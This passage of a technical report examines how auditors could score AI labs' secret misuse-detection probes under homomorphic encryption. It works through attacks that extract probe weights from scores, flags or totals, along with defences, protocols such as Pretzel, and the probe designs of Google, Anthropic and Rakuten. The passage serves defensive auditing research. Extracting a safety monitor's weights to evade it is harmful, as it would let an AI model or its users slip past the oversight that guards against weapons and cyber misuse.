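A client with fewer than d + 1 scores still learns something about the weights. Suppose it has only the first two scores of the toy example, 5 for (1, 0, 1) and 2 for (0, 1, 1). The weights could be (5 − t, 2 − t, t) for any number t. The client can still predict that (1, 1, 2), the sum of the two inputs, will score 7, because t cancels out. It can't predict the score of (1, 1, 0), which is 7 − 2t and could be any number. In general, n scores determine the part of w that lies in the span of the n inputs, meaning all the vectors the client can build by adding multiples of them, and leave the rest of w completely undetermined.

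Activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so a client may be able to copy a probe closely without fitting all d weights. Suppose, for illustration, that d = 4096 and 300 directions account for 95% of the variation in a probe's scores. The client can look for the directions in which its own activations vary most without sending any queries, then use 1,000 scores to fit only 300 weights. The remaining 5% acts as noise in the fit, so the unexplained share is about 5% × (1 + 300/699), or 7%. The copy would predict about 93% of the variation in new scores, using a quarter of the scores that exact extraction needs. If activations varied equally in all directions, the same 1,000 scores would let the client predict only 1000/4096, or about 24%, of the variation.

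The number of directions that matter depends on the model, the layer and the probe. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found that the final activations of larger models use nearly every available dimension (4,096 of 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, give or take two), while those of GPT-2 Small use 757 of 768. These counts matter for exact extraction, but they include directions in which the activations hardly vary, so they don't rule out an early copy.

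An experiment from 2016 suggests that early copies are a realistic threat. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown weights and biases using 41,216 equations, a tenth of the number needed for an exact solution. Their copy's probabilities differed from the original's by about one part in a thousand. The model was a softmax classifier (logistic regression for many classes) with 40 outputs, so the result may not carry over to a probe with one score.

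### Rounding and noise

Rounding scores would not protect the weights much, even if a lab could do it under additive encryption. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on softmax models with rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and one of the services they studied already reported only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only the predicted class.

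The lab can easily add noise to an encrypted reply by encrypting a random number and adding it. If the toy scores come back as 5.3, 1.9 and 1.2 instead of 5, 2 and 1, the client solves for weights of (2.3, −1.1, 3.0) instead of (2, −1, 3). But if the client has more scores than unknowns, it can use least squares, which finds the weights that best fit all the scores, and much of the noise averages out.

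Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and let X be the table whose n rows are the client's inputs. The errors in the estimated weights then have the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. If the inputs are normally distributed and the bias is already known, the typical error of the copy on a new activation is

σ · √(d/(n − d − 1))

For d = 4096, this error is about 2.1σ after 5,000 scores, σ after 8,193 and σ/3 after 40,961. So the copy is as accurate as the lab's noisy replies after roughly 2d queries, and more accurate after that.

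The noise also distorts the audit. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless conversations follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its threshold gives a true false-positive rate of 1%. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the measured rate only to 1.03%, but a client with 8,193 scores can still copy the probe with an error of 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the measured rate is 1.9%, almost twice the true one, and a client with 40,961 scores still gets a copy with an error of about 0.17. An auditor who knows σ can correct for part of the distortion, but needs more conversations to do so.

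The encrypted exchange weakens noise further in two ways. A malicious client can multiply its input by 1,000, which scales up the score but not the noise, so the lab must limit the range of inputs for the noise to matter. The client can also send the same activation many times and average the replies. An ordinary service could recognise the repeats and return the same noisy answer each time, but this lab cannot recognise them because each fresh encryption of the activation looks new.

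### Query caps and differential privacy

A cap below d queries makes exact extraction from honest inputs impossible. It would be easier to enforce on a few auditors under contract than on the public. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that a cap on a public service requires the provider to track every user's queries, and that attackers can open many accounts. Auditors could also pool their results, and five clients with 1,000 scores each would have more than the 4,097 equations they need. The cap therefore has to cover all clients together for as long as the lab uses the same weights. Retraining the probe resets the count only if the weights change substantially, which may not happen if the lab retrains on mostly the same data. A cap of 1,000 also doesn't stop a client that needs only 33 packed queries.

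Differential privacy is a more formal way to choose the amount of noise. Its basic version requires that replacing the secret with a similar one change the probability of any reply by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The secret is usually the training data, and two datasets count as similar if they differ in one record. Protecting the training data this way doesn't prevent extraction, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. A training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to 0 perfectly protects the privacy of the people in the data, but a client can still solve for the weights. They suggest making the weights the secret, so that a client could not tell two similar weight vectors apart, but leave open how to do this and how much noise it would take.

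Each reply weakens the protection, so the noise needed grows quickly with the number of replies. Suppose the lab wants to hide differences in the weights that would shift a score by at most 0.01, and allows a total ε of 1 for 1,000 replies. With the simplest accounting, each reply gets ε = 0.001 and needs noise on a scale of 0.01/0.001 = 10. More careful accounting with Gaussian noise, which allows a failure probability of one in 100,000, reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5. That much noise would still make a false-positive rate of 1% look like about 10% in the example above.

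Published tests show the same trade-off. *Marich* (2023) found that adding noise to a model's outputs protected the model at small values of ε but might not help much at larger ones. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that the extraction rate under an earlier scheme for yes-or-no classifiers could still come close to 90% when the attacker sent many queries. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) proposes a scheme for linear and logistic regression that varies the privacy budget unpredictably between groups of queries, to keep a service useful for ordinary customers while blocking anyone who floods it with queries. An auditor who needs thousands of precise scores is hard to tell apart from an attacker flooding the service.

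### Returning only the flag

A flag carries at most one bit, so a client needs at least 65,536 flags to determine 65,536 bits of weights. The client can't learn the weights' overall size from flags, because doubling the weights, the bias and the threshold together changes no flag, but it needs only their proportions to build a copy that gives the same flags.

The standard attack, published by Lowd and Meek in 2005, searches for the points where the flag switches on or off. Suppose the toy probe with w = (2, −1, 3) raises a flag when the score is above 4. The client sets two coordinates to 0 and varies the third, halving the interval with each query to find the switching point. This point is 2 for the first coordinate, −4 for the second and 4/3 for the third. At each point the weight times the coordinate equals 4, so the weights are proportional to 1/2, −1/4 and 3/4, or equivalently to 2,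 −1 and 3.

Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this attack, and 5,650 at most, which is 50 times as many as with probabilities. They also trained a copy in rounds, each time requesting labels for the inputs on which the current copy's predictions were least certain. With 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) treats extraction from labels as active learning, which studies how to learn from as few labels as possible.

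These models had 41 unknowns on average, so the two attacks took about 50 and 20 queries per unknown. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, the first attack would need roughly 205,000 flags for a probe with d = 4096, and the second would need roughly 83,000. The 99% figure may also overstate how well the second attack would work against a probe, because a copy that never flags anything agrees 99% of the time with a probe that flags 1% of conversations.

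An answer chosen from many labels can reveal more than one bit. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a language model's output numbers while seeing only the most likely token. The interface let them add a bonus to chosen tokens, and they adjusted the bonuses until a different token became the most likely. Their best method recovered 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per number, or about 5 bits per query. If a lab ran several probes and returned a flag for each, every conversation could also reveal several bits.

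Attacks have improved quickly against small neural networks that return only flags, which a lab might use instead of a linear probe to make extraction harder. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered the weights of networks from labels alone, but its running time grew exponentially and its demonstrations stopped at four neurons, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Their own method needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial running time. In August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* made this method several orders of magnitude faster by replacing its slowest step, which sorts points on the decision boundary by the neuron they belong to. In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic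 Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* showed how to recover certain weights that the attacker cannot reach directly, by using their effect on the next layer.

### Returning only totals

To calculate recall and the false-positive rate, the client only needs to know how many target conversations and how many harmless ones the probe flags, not which ones. With 500 conversations of each kind, each count is between 0 and 500, so the two together carry at most 2 × log₂(501), or about 18 bits.

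The table compares the options for a probe with d = 4096 and 16-bit weights. The last column gives the smallest number of replies that could contain all 65,536 bits of w, though an approximate copy would take fewer.

| What the lab returns | Most bits per reply | Replies needed for all of w |
|---|---|---|
| Score, inputs unchecked, 2048-bit N | about 2,048 | 33 |
| Score, with random digits above the lowest 44 bits | 44 | 1,490 |
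| Flag | 1 | 65,536 |
| Two totals for 1,000 conversations | 18 | about 3,650 |

Additive encryption can produce the total of many conversations' scores, since that total is w times the sum of their activations, plus the bias once for each conversation. But the total does not give the error rate. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same total as scores of 5 and 5, yet a threshold of 6 flags one conversation in the first pair and none in the second. To count flags, the lab and the client need a protocol that compares hidden scores with the threshold.

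A malicious client could misuse the totals too. It could submit 500 invented vectors, evenly spaced along a line, and use the number of flags to locate the probe's boundary on that line. It could also run the same audit twice, adding one conversation the second time, and subtract the totals to find that conversation's flag. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 flags to the totals hides any single flag with ε = 1, and changes the measured false-positive rate on 500 harmless conversations by only about 0.3 percentage points.

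## Returning a flag instead of a score: private spam filtering and photo search

Returning only flags makes a probe much harder to copy, but it requires comparing a hidden score with a threshold, which additive encryption can't do on its own. Gupta, Fingler and colleagues (2016) solved this problem for email with Pretzel, a working prototype. The email provider runs its secret spam filter on messages it cannot read, and the user learns only whether each message is spam.

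Email providers had said publicly that end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, conflicts with spam filtering. In spam filtering, as in an audit of a lab's probes, one side has a secret classifier and the other has private text.

The filter is also the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, each of which shows whether the email contains a particular word. Gupta and colleagues support logistic regression and two other linear methods, which classified 98.1% to 99.4% of messages correctly on three collections of emails. The filters have up to 5 million features, but an average email in one author's account contained only 692 of them. A probe's input has far fewer coordinates, but nearly all of them are non-zero.

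### Encrypting the weights instead of the data

In the protocol of Joye and Petitcolas described earlier, the client encrypts its data. In Pretzel the provider encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key:

1. The provider encrypts each weight and the bias and sends them to the client, which stores them and reuses them for every email.
2. The client multiplies each encrypted weight by the matching entry of x and adds up the results. This gives an encrypted score, which the client cannot decrypt.
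3. The client adds a random number to the encrypted score and sends the result to the provider. This step is called blinding.
4. The provider decrypts the result and gets the score plus the random number.
5. The two sides run a garbled circuit, a protocol for computing on two parties' secrets. The provider enters the blinded score and the client enters its random number. The circuit subtracts one from the other, applies the threshold and gives the flag to the client.

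Suppose the weights are (2, 5), the client's vector is (3, 2) and the threshold is 10. The provider sends E(2) and E(5), from which the client computes E(16). The client adds the random number 7341 and returns E(7357). The provider decrypts this to get 7357. The circuit then computes 7357 − 7341 = 16, which is above 10, so the client learns that the answer is yes. The provider learns nothing about the email.

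The random number has to be much longer than the score. If both ranged from 0 to 99, a blinded value of 198 could only mean a score of 99. If the random number has 40 more binary digits than the score, the chance that the blinded value helps the provider tell two possible scores apart is less than one in a trillion. The client also has to encrypt its random number with fresh randomness. Otherwise the provider could learn about x from the randomness in the reply, just as a client could learn about w in the original protocol.

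Joye and Petitcolas describe the same reversal for protocols that return a score. The client adds a random number, drawn from the whole message range, to the encrypted score. The lab decrypts the sum and sends it back, and the client subtracts the random number. For a probe with d = 4096 and a 2048-bit N, the lab sends 2 MiB of encrypted weights once. Each conversation then takes 768 bytes of traffic instead of 2 MiB, so an audit with 1,000 conversations needs about 3 MB instead of 2 GiB.

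The reversal also means that someone who stored the ciphertexts and later broke them with a quantum computer could learn the lab's weights, which the lab may have retired by then, but not a patient's conversation. The score stays perfectly hidden no matter how much computing power the lab has, because it is masked by a random number drawn evenly from the whole range.

### How a garbled circuit compares two secrets

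A garbled circuit starts with an ordinary circuit of logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose wires carry zeros and ones. The provider picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it makes a table with one row for each possible combination of inputs. In each row, it encrypts the key for the output under the matching pair of input keys, then it shuffles the rows. The client receives one key for each input wire, so it can open only one row per gate. It works through the circuit without knowing which keys stand for 0 and which for 1, until the provider reveals what the key for the last wire means.

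The client needs the keys that match its own input, but it can't reveal that input to the provider. It gets the keys through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the provider offers two keys and the client receives one without the provider learning which.

The circuit could compute the whole score, but multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 2,000 gates, so a probe with 4,096 weights would need over 8 million gates for the multiplications alone. A single comparison takes far less work, and Gupta and colleagues measured it at 71 microseconds of processor time and about 2.5 kB of traffic. They therefore use additive encryption for the weighted sum and the circuit only for the final comparison. The lab can also keep its threshold secret, because the threshold is part of its own input.

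### Replacing Paillier with a lattice scheme

Pretzel's starting design used Paillier encryption, so the provider had to decrypt a ciphertext for every email, which took 0.7 milliseconds on the test machine. Gupta and colleagues switched to a lattice-based additive scheme, which cut decryption to 0.031 milliseconds and encryption from 2.5 to 0.103 milliseconds. Their Paillier ciphertexts were 256 bytes long, which implies a 1024-bit N, so the speed difference between the two schemes would be larger at key sizes that are safe today.

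Lattice schemes hide a message with a small random error. Suppose the secret key is (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 1000. To encrypt the message 4, the key holder picks two random numbers, say 12 and 40, and computes

12·3 + 40·5 + 100·4 + 2 = 638

where 2 is the random error. The ciphertext is (12, 40, 638). To decrypt it, the key holder subtracts 12·3 + 40·5 = 236, gets 402, and rounds to the nearest hundred, which gives back 4.

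Adding two ciphertexts entry by entry adds their messages. For example, (12, 40, 638) is an encryption of 4, and (7, 21, 425) is an encryption of 3 with error −1. Their sum modulo 1000 is (19, 61, 63). Decrypting it with the key (3, 5) gives 63 − (19·3 + 61·5) = −299, which is 701 modulo 1000. This rounds to 700, which stands for 7. Without the errors, an attacker who knew a few messages could solve for the secret key, as a client solves for a probe's weights. With errors, and with hundreds or thousands of unknowns instead of two, nobody knows a fast method. Practical schemes use a version of this problem called ring learning with errors, which *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* describes as resistant to quantum computers. Gupta and colleagues noted that the assumption that this problem is hard was relatively new, which is usually a disadvantage in cryptography.

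Multiplying a ciphertext also multiplies its error. Multiplying by 30 would turn an error of 2 into 60, and the message would round to the wrong value, so the scheme's parameters must leave enough room for the error to grow. The error can also reveal the multiplier to a client that holds the key. If the client encrypts a number with error 2 and gets back a ciphertext with error 6, it can tell that the lab multiplied by 3. To prevent this, the lab has to add a much larger random error to its reply, which serves the same purpose as re-randomising a Paillier ciphertext.

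### Packing many weights into one ciphertext

Pretzel's lattice ciphertexts take up 16 KB each, 64 times as much as the Paillier ones, but each can hold 1,024 numbers. An older packing method put only numbers for the same feature into one ciphertext. A spam filter in Pretzel has two numbers per word, one for spam and one for legitimate mail, so this method would have left 1,022 places empty in each ciphertext.

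Gupta and colleagues fill the empty places with the numbers for other words. The client then has to add numbers in different places of the same ciphertext, which it does by shifting them. Suppose a ciphertext contains 1234, which stands for the weights 12 and 34. Multiplying by 100 gives 123400, and adding the original gives 124634. The middle two digits, 46, are the sum of 12 and 34.

This made the lattice scheme practical, as the sizes for a filter with 5 million features show:

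| Form of the spam filter | Size |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 107.3 MB |
| Paillier | 1.3 GB |
| Lattice scheme, older packing | 76.3 GB |
| Lattice scheme, Pretzel's packing | 183.5 MB |

The storage savings add some computing time for the client, because a shift plus an addition takes 70 microseconds, while an addition alone takes 3.

### What private filtering costs

For short emails with 200 features, the provider used 2.7 times as much processor time as it would have needed to filter the plain text. For an email of average length it used only 0.65 times as much, because the client took over the work that grows with the number of words. Each email added 19.6 KB of traffic, about a quarter of the size of an average email. A long email with 5,000 features took the client 358 milliseconds, so processing 150 emails a day would take it less than a minute.

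Gupta and colleagues give a higher overall figure, up to 5.4 times the resources used by a system without privacy. The figure comes from network traffic in a different application, which sorts emails into 2,048 topics for advertising. That application also needs more storage, about 720 MB for a model with 20,000 features.

Applying a probe with d = 4096 to a conversation would take about as long as filtering a long email. At 70 microseconds per coordinate, the client would need about 0.29 seconds per conversation. For 1,000 conversations, that would be about five minutes, with about 20 MB of traffic. The encrypted weights would fit into four ciphertexts, or 64 KB. These estimates assume that the lab and the client round weights and activations to 8 bits. A score with 4,096 terms then needs about 28 bits, which fits the 32-bit comparisons in Pretzel. The lab would have to check that the rounding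 doesn't change too many flags.

### Clients and providers that misbehave

Gupta and colleagues designed Pretzel to withstand parties that deviate from the protocol. They use a stronger variant of garbled circuits, and both sides contribute randomness to the encryption parameters so that the provider cannot rig them. A client learns at most one bit per email, even when it submits huge invented coordinates that could expose 127 weights if the client received a single score instead.

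They concede that a client could still work out the filter by composing emails and checking which are flagged, then pass it on to spammers. They suggest that the provider might defend against this by revising the filter from time to time and maintaining different versions. A lab could also revise its probe if the auditor came back to check the new version, but giving auditors a special version would defeat the purpose of the audit.

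Pretzel also doesn't guarantee that the circuit computes the right function. A provider could build one that ignores the score and calls every email legitimate. Gupta and colleagues expect providers not to do this, because a provider that offers spam filtering wants it to work. A lab under audit has different incentives and could raise the threshold for the audit, which would lower both the false-positive rate and recall. An auditor who tested only harmless conversations would not notice the drop in recall.

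### A comparison that leaves each side with one bit

Joye and Petitcolas produce the flag without a garbled circuit, using only additive encryption and one message in each direction. As in Pretzel, the client computes with encrypted weights and blinds the result. The lab subtracts the threshold from the bias in advance, so the probe raises a flag when the score is at least 0. The score is at least 0 exactly when the lab's blinded score is at least as large as the client's random number, so the two sides only need to compare these two numbers. They do this with a later version of the Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard (DGK) method that splits the answer between them.

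Suppose the client's number is 5 and the lab's is 6, or 101 and 110 in binary. The larger number is the one with a 1 at the first position where the two differ. The client encrypts each of its bits under its own key and sends them to the lab. For each position, the lab computes an encryption of

client's bit − lab's bit + 1 + number of earlier positions where the bits differ

This is 0 only at the first position where the bits differ, and only if the lab has the 1 there. In the example, the values are 1, 0 and 3. The lab can compute these values with additive encryption because it knows its own bits. Where the lab's bit is 0, the two bits differ if the client's bit is 1, so the lab uses the client's encrypted bit directly. Where the lab's bit is 1, it uses 1 minus the client's encrypted bit.

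The lab then multiplies each encrypted value by a random number, which turns the 1 and the 3 into random numbers but leaves the 0 unchanged. It shuffles the results and returns them, and the client checks whether any decrypt to 0.

So far the client would learn the answer directly. To prevent this, the lab tosses a coin beforehand. On heads it proceeds as above. On tails it reverses the sign of the difference between the bits, so that a 0 would mean that the client's number is larger. In the example the values on tails are 1, 2 and 1, and the client finds no 0. (An additional value deals with the case where the two numbers are equal.)

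| Coin | Lab's bit | Client finds a 0 | Client's bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ. Here it is 1 in both cases, which correctly indicates that the lab's number is at least as large as the client's. Each bit alone looks like a coin toss, so neither side knows the answer until the other reveals its bit.

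Joye and Petitcolas eliminate this last message by replacing the coin with a particular bit of the blinded score. The bit looks random to the lab, but the client can correct for it using the matching bit of its own random number, and so gets the flag as soon as the lab replies.

The messages are larger than for a score because every bit of the client's number needs its own ciphertext. With 30 features and a 2048-bit N, the lab publishes about 16 kB of encrypted weights once, and each comparison takes about 56 kB in each direction. With d = 4096 the encrypted weights grow to 2 MiB, but the comparison grows only to about 60 kB in each direction, since the score is just 8 bits longer. The approximate traffic for such a probe is:

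| Method | Sent once | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Score, client encrypts the activation | only the public key | 2 MiB |
| Score, lab encrypts the weights | 2 MiB | 768 bytes |
| Flag, Pretzel with 8-bit numbers | 64 KB | 20 KB |
| Flag, DGK comparison | 2 MiB | 120 kB |

The DGK protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, while Pretzel also limits what malicious ones can learn.

Joye and Petitcolas also offer a much more efficient way to return a flag, but without a proof of security. The client encrypts its data as in the original protocol, and the lab multiplies the encrypted score by a large random number and adds a smaller one. The client decrypts the result and looks only at its sign. With 30 features, this takes about 15 kB in one direction and less than 1 kB in the other. However, the size of the result still leaks information about the size of the score, and Joye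 and Petitcolas advise care. If the random multiplier is drawn uniformly from its range, a client that sends the same activation 100 times could average the logarithms of the replies and estimate the score's distance from the threshold to within about 10%, which is close to having the raw score again.

### Counting flags without seeing them

The two bits of the DGK comparison can also give an auditor the number of flags without showing which conversations the probe flagged. The lab has to keep the coin toss secret from the client, who would otherwise learn the individual flags.

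Suppose the client's bits for three conversations are 1, 0 and 1, and the lab's are 1, 1 and 0. The client encrypts its bits under its own key and sends them to the lab. The lab keeps the client's encrypted bit where the lab's bit is 0, and replaces the encryption of the client's bit m with an encryption of 1 − m where the lab's bit is 1. This gives encryptions of the three flags, which are 0, 1 and 1. The lab adds them, re-randomises the sum and returns an encryption of 2. Joye and Petitcolas use a similar step to keep intermediate results hidden inside a neural network.

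To count the flags, the client sends one more 512-byte ciphertext per conversation, and the lab sends a single reply for the whole batch. If the client submits harmless and target conversations in separate batches, the two totals give the false-positive rate and recall. But a malicious client could send 10, 100 and 1000 instead of bits and work out every flag from the total, so the lab would need a proof that each ciphertext contains a 0 or a 1.

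### Photo search on a billion devices

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people search their photos for landmarks. The phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark, turns it into an embedding, rounds the entries to 8 bits and encrypts them. Apple's server compares the encrypted embedding with its own unencrypted landmark embeddings and returns encrypted similarity scores and the landmarks' names. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. Each similarity score is a weighted sum, like a probe's score, so this is Joye and Petitcolas's original arrangement, with encrypted data and plaintext weights. Apple uses a lattice scheme called BFV instead of Paillier.

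Comparing each photo with every landmark would take too long, so the phone sends the server the label of a group of similar landmarks to search. This label would reveal something about the photo, so phones mix in fake queries and send everything through a relay run by another company, which conceals the phones' network addresses. A probe audit doesn't have this problem because there is only one weight vector to compare with.

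Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple’s Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, report that Apple's encrypted features run on over a billion devices. For a test database of 3.2 million entries and an assumed 10,000 processor cores, they report a capacity of more than 25,000 queries per second, at 0.56 MB per query including fake queries. An audit that scores a few thousand activations against one probe is far smaller, so computing power should not be an obstacle.

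Apple's system provides much less evidence about whether a server can hide its weights. Rishi and Mughees considered sending the landmark embeddings to every phone, but rejected this because of their size (1.2 GB for 5 million), not to keep them secret. A probe with 4,096 16-bit weights takes only 8 KiB, and the lab withholds it purely to keep it secret. For this kind of search, *Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the documentation of Apple's public software library, guarantees only that the server does not learn the client's vector. For a related lookup method, it warns that clients may learn entries they did not ask for. Since the phone decrypts similarity scores, a determined user could solve for a landmark's embedding the same way as for a probe's weights.

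### When the authority gets the result

With encrypted weights, the result can also go to the owner of the weights. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposes this for surveillance, with an authority running encrypted detectors on people's private data and learning only about suspected criminals. A tutorial inspired by Trask's work, n1analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), shows the exchange with a linear spam filter. Alice encrypts her filter with Paillier and sends it to Bob. Bob scores his own emails with it and returns the encrypted scores to Alice, who decrypts them without Bob learning which emails the filter caught.

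Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*, built such a detector for messages that support the terrorist group ISIS. In their scenario, a government sends an encrypted logistic regression to every citizen's phone. The phone scores each outgoing message and returns the encrypted score, and a high score can justify a warrant to read the messages. Bowditch and colleagues compare this to an airport metal detector, which singles out a few passengers for a search. The classifier was right about 93% of the time with 1,000 features and about 95% with 7,000. If it flagged 5% of harmless messages and one message in 100,000 were a real target, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every target.

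When the authority receives the result, the citizen never sees a score and so cannot extract the weights, but the citizen's private data is at risk. The authority chooses the weights, and nobody else can inspect them. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, a message that contains three chosen words 2, 0 and 1 times scores 102, so the digits of the score, read from right to left, are the word counts. A score under a 2048-bit key has room for over 600 such counts. Bowditch and colleagues acknowledge that the authority could recover messages by adding an encrypted function that returns its input, but they assume that it does not want to. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) calls it a systemic flaw in such schemes that users control neither the keys nor the function that runs on their messages.

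A garbled circuit can reduce this risk by limiting how much the authority learns. In Pretzel's topic application, the provider receives the result, but it is only one of 2,048 topics, or 11 bits per email. A provider could still design its topics to learn something specific about a particular email. It could also submit the same email repeatedly to collect more bits, so clients refuse to process an email twice. Clients can also opt out secretly, because they build the circuit in this application and can make it return an arbitrary topic.

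In a probe audit, sending the flags to the lab would protect the weights completely, but the auditor would have to trust the error rates the lab reported.

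## Which deployed probes could be scored this way: Google, Anthropic and Rakuten

The calculations so far are for a probe that applies one secret weight vector to one activation. Google, Anthropic and the Japanese internet company Rakuten have all described probes they use in live products, and all of these are somewhat more complicated.

Additive encryption can handle some of the complications, because only the lab's part of the calculation has to be a weighted sum. The client can do any calculation on its activations before encrypting them, and on the scores after decrypting them, as long as it doesn't need the lab's secret numbers. A probe can therefore be scored this way if all its secret weights belong to a single weighted sum, but not if a non-linear step separates one set of secret weights from another.

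### What the three companies run

Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared many designs on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and selected one for further experiments. They write that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the selected probe may not be the one in production.

Anthropic uses a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every exchange while the model is writing and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also has probes for cyber misuse, which Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced alongside Claude Opus 4.6 in February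 2026. The announcement does not give their architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether those probes could be scored this way.

Rakuten's probe finds personal information in messages to its AI agents so that the company can filter it out before further processing. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the probe with Rakuten and describes the work in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The probe reads a small "sidecar" model that runs alongside the model that answers the user.

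| | Google's selected probe | Anthropic's probe | Rakuten's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model it reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one middle layer | the guarded Claude model, all layers | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 |
| How it scores a token | small neural network, then ten attention heads | one weighted sum | sparse autoencoder, then random forest |
| How it combines tokens | highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | moving average, checked as the reply grows | each token gets its own label |

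### Joined layers and moving averages

Anthropic's probe comes closest to the simple case. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers end to end and apply one weight vector to the result. In their example, a model with 46 layers and activations of length 4,096 gives a vector with 188,416 entries. If the client encrypts this vector with Paillier, the ciphertexts total 92 MiB and take about half an hour to compute on one core. If the lab encrypts its weights instead, it sends 92 MiB once, and each score needs only 768 bytes of traffic.

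Reading fewer layers would save work but weaken the probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the safeguards. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, the version that read all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Versions that read fewer layers did worse.

A single token can get a high score by accident, so the probe smooths its scores with an exponential moving average:

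averageₜ = α · scoreₜ + (1 − α) · averageₜ₋₁

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the token scores 0, 8 and 0 give the averages 0, 4 and 2. Each average is a weighted sum of the scores. The last one, for example, is ½ · 0 + ¼ · 8 + ⅛ · 0 = 2. The client can apply the same fractions to its activations and encrypt only the result, as it would for a plain average. To do this, it needs to know α but not the probe's weights.

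This probe's training method is more complicated because it uses exponentials of the tokens' scores to emphasise those that look most harmful. This does not affect the audit, since the lab finishes training before the exchange begins and needs only the resulting weights.

### Taking a maximum

Anthropic's system checks the moving average throughout the reply and escalates the exchange when the average passes the threshold. Escalation therefore depends on the highest average, which is 4 in the example. The client needs a separate score for each token, as with any maximum over tokens.

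If the lab returns these scores, a 1,000-token conversation gives the client 1,000 equations instead of one. The client could solve for a probe with d = 4096 after five such conversations, and for the larger probe's 188,416 weights and its bias after 189. An ordinary audit would include more conversations than that.

The maximum is much easier to handle if the client receives only a flag, because the highest score is above the threshold exactly when at least one score is. The garbled circuit in Pretzel, the private spam filter, could therefore compare each token's score with the threshold and reveal to the client only whether any score was above it. At Pretzel's speed, the comparisons for 1,000 tokens would take about 0.07 seconds and 2.5 MB of traffic.

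Computing the encrypted scores takes much longer. At 70 microseconds per coordinate, the client would need about 13 seconds for each vector with 188,416 entries, or nearly four hours for 1,000 tokens on one core. It could instead check the average once every 16 tokens, the length of the smoothing window that Cunningham and colleagues used in training. That would take 14 minutes, but the client would miss any flag caused by a short peak between two checks.

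### Hidden layers and attention

Google's selected probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network. Each unit in the network's hidden layer computes a weighted sum, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. The probe then applies more weights to these results.

With additive encryption, the lab can't replace negative sums with zero, as ReLU does, because it can't see which encrypted sums are negative. If two units compute 3 and −2, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1. The lab could return the encrypted sums to the client, which would decrypt them, apply ReLU, encrypt the results and send them back for the next step, but the client could then solve for the hidden layer's weights.

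The probe next uses attention to set how much each token counts. An attention head has two secret weight vectors, q and v. If the small network outputs y for a token, the head computes a relevance q·y and a value v·y. The head then averages the values, weighting each token in proportion to e^(q·y). Suppose two tokens have values of 2 and 6 and relevances of 0 and ln 3. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the head outputs (1 · 2 + 3 · 6)/4 = 5, while a plain average would give 4.

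The client can't do this averaging before encryption because the token weights depend on the secret q. The lab can't do it on the encrypted data because the averaging requires exponentials and a division. In a simpler attention probe without the small network, the lab could return the relevance and value of every token and let the client do the rest. With ten heads, the client would receive 20 numbers per token and could solve for all 20 secret vectors after about five conversations of 1,000 tokens.

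Google's selected probe computes the attention average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Other cryptographic protocols can evaluate all these steps, but much more slowly. For 1,000 tokens, a hidden layer with 100 units would need 100,000 weighted sums and 100,000 comparisons. At Pretzel's speed, the sums would take about eight hours and the comparisons about seven seconds.

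*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear score with products of activation entries, first in pairs and then in larger groups. This kind of non-linear probe is easier to handle because the products don't depend on the lab's secret weights, so the client can compute them before encryption. If the activation is (2, 3), the client sends encryptions of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the lab applies a weight to each. With d = 4096 there are about 8.4 million pairs, including squares, and their ciphertexts take up 4 GiB. The probe averages the activations over all tokens first, so the client needs only one such set per conversation. There are about 11.5 billion products of three entries, too many to handle this way.

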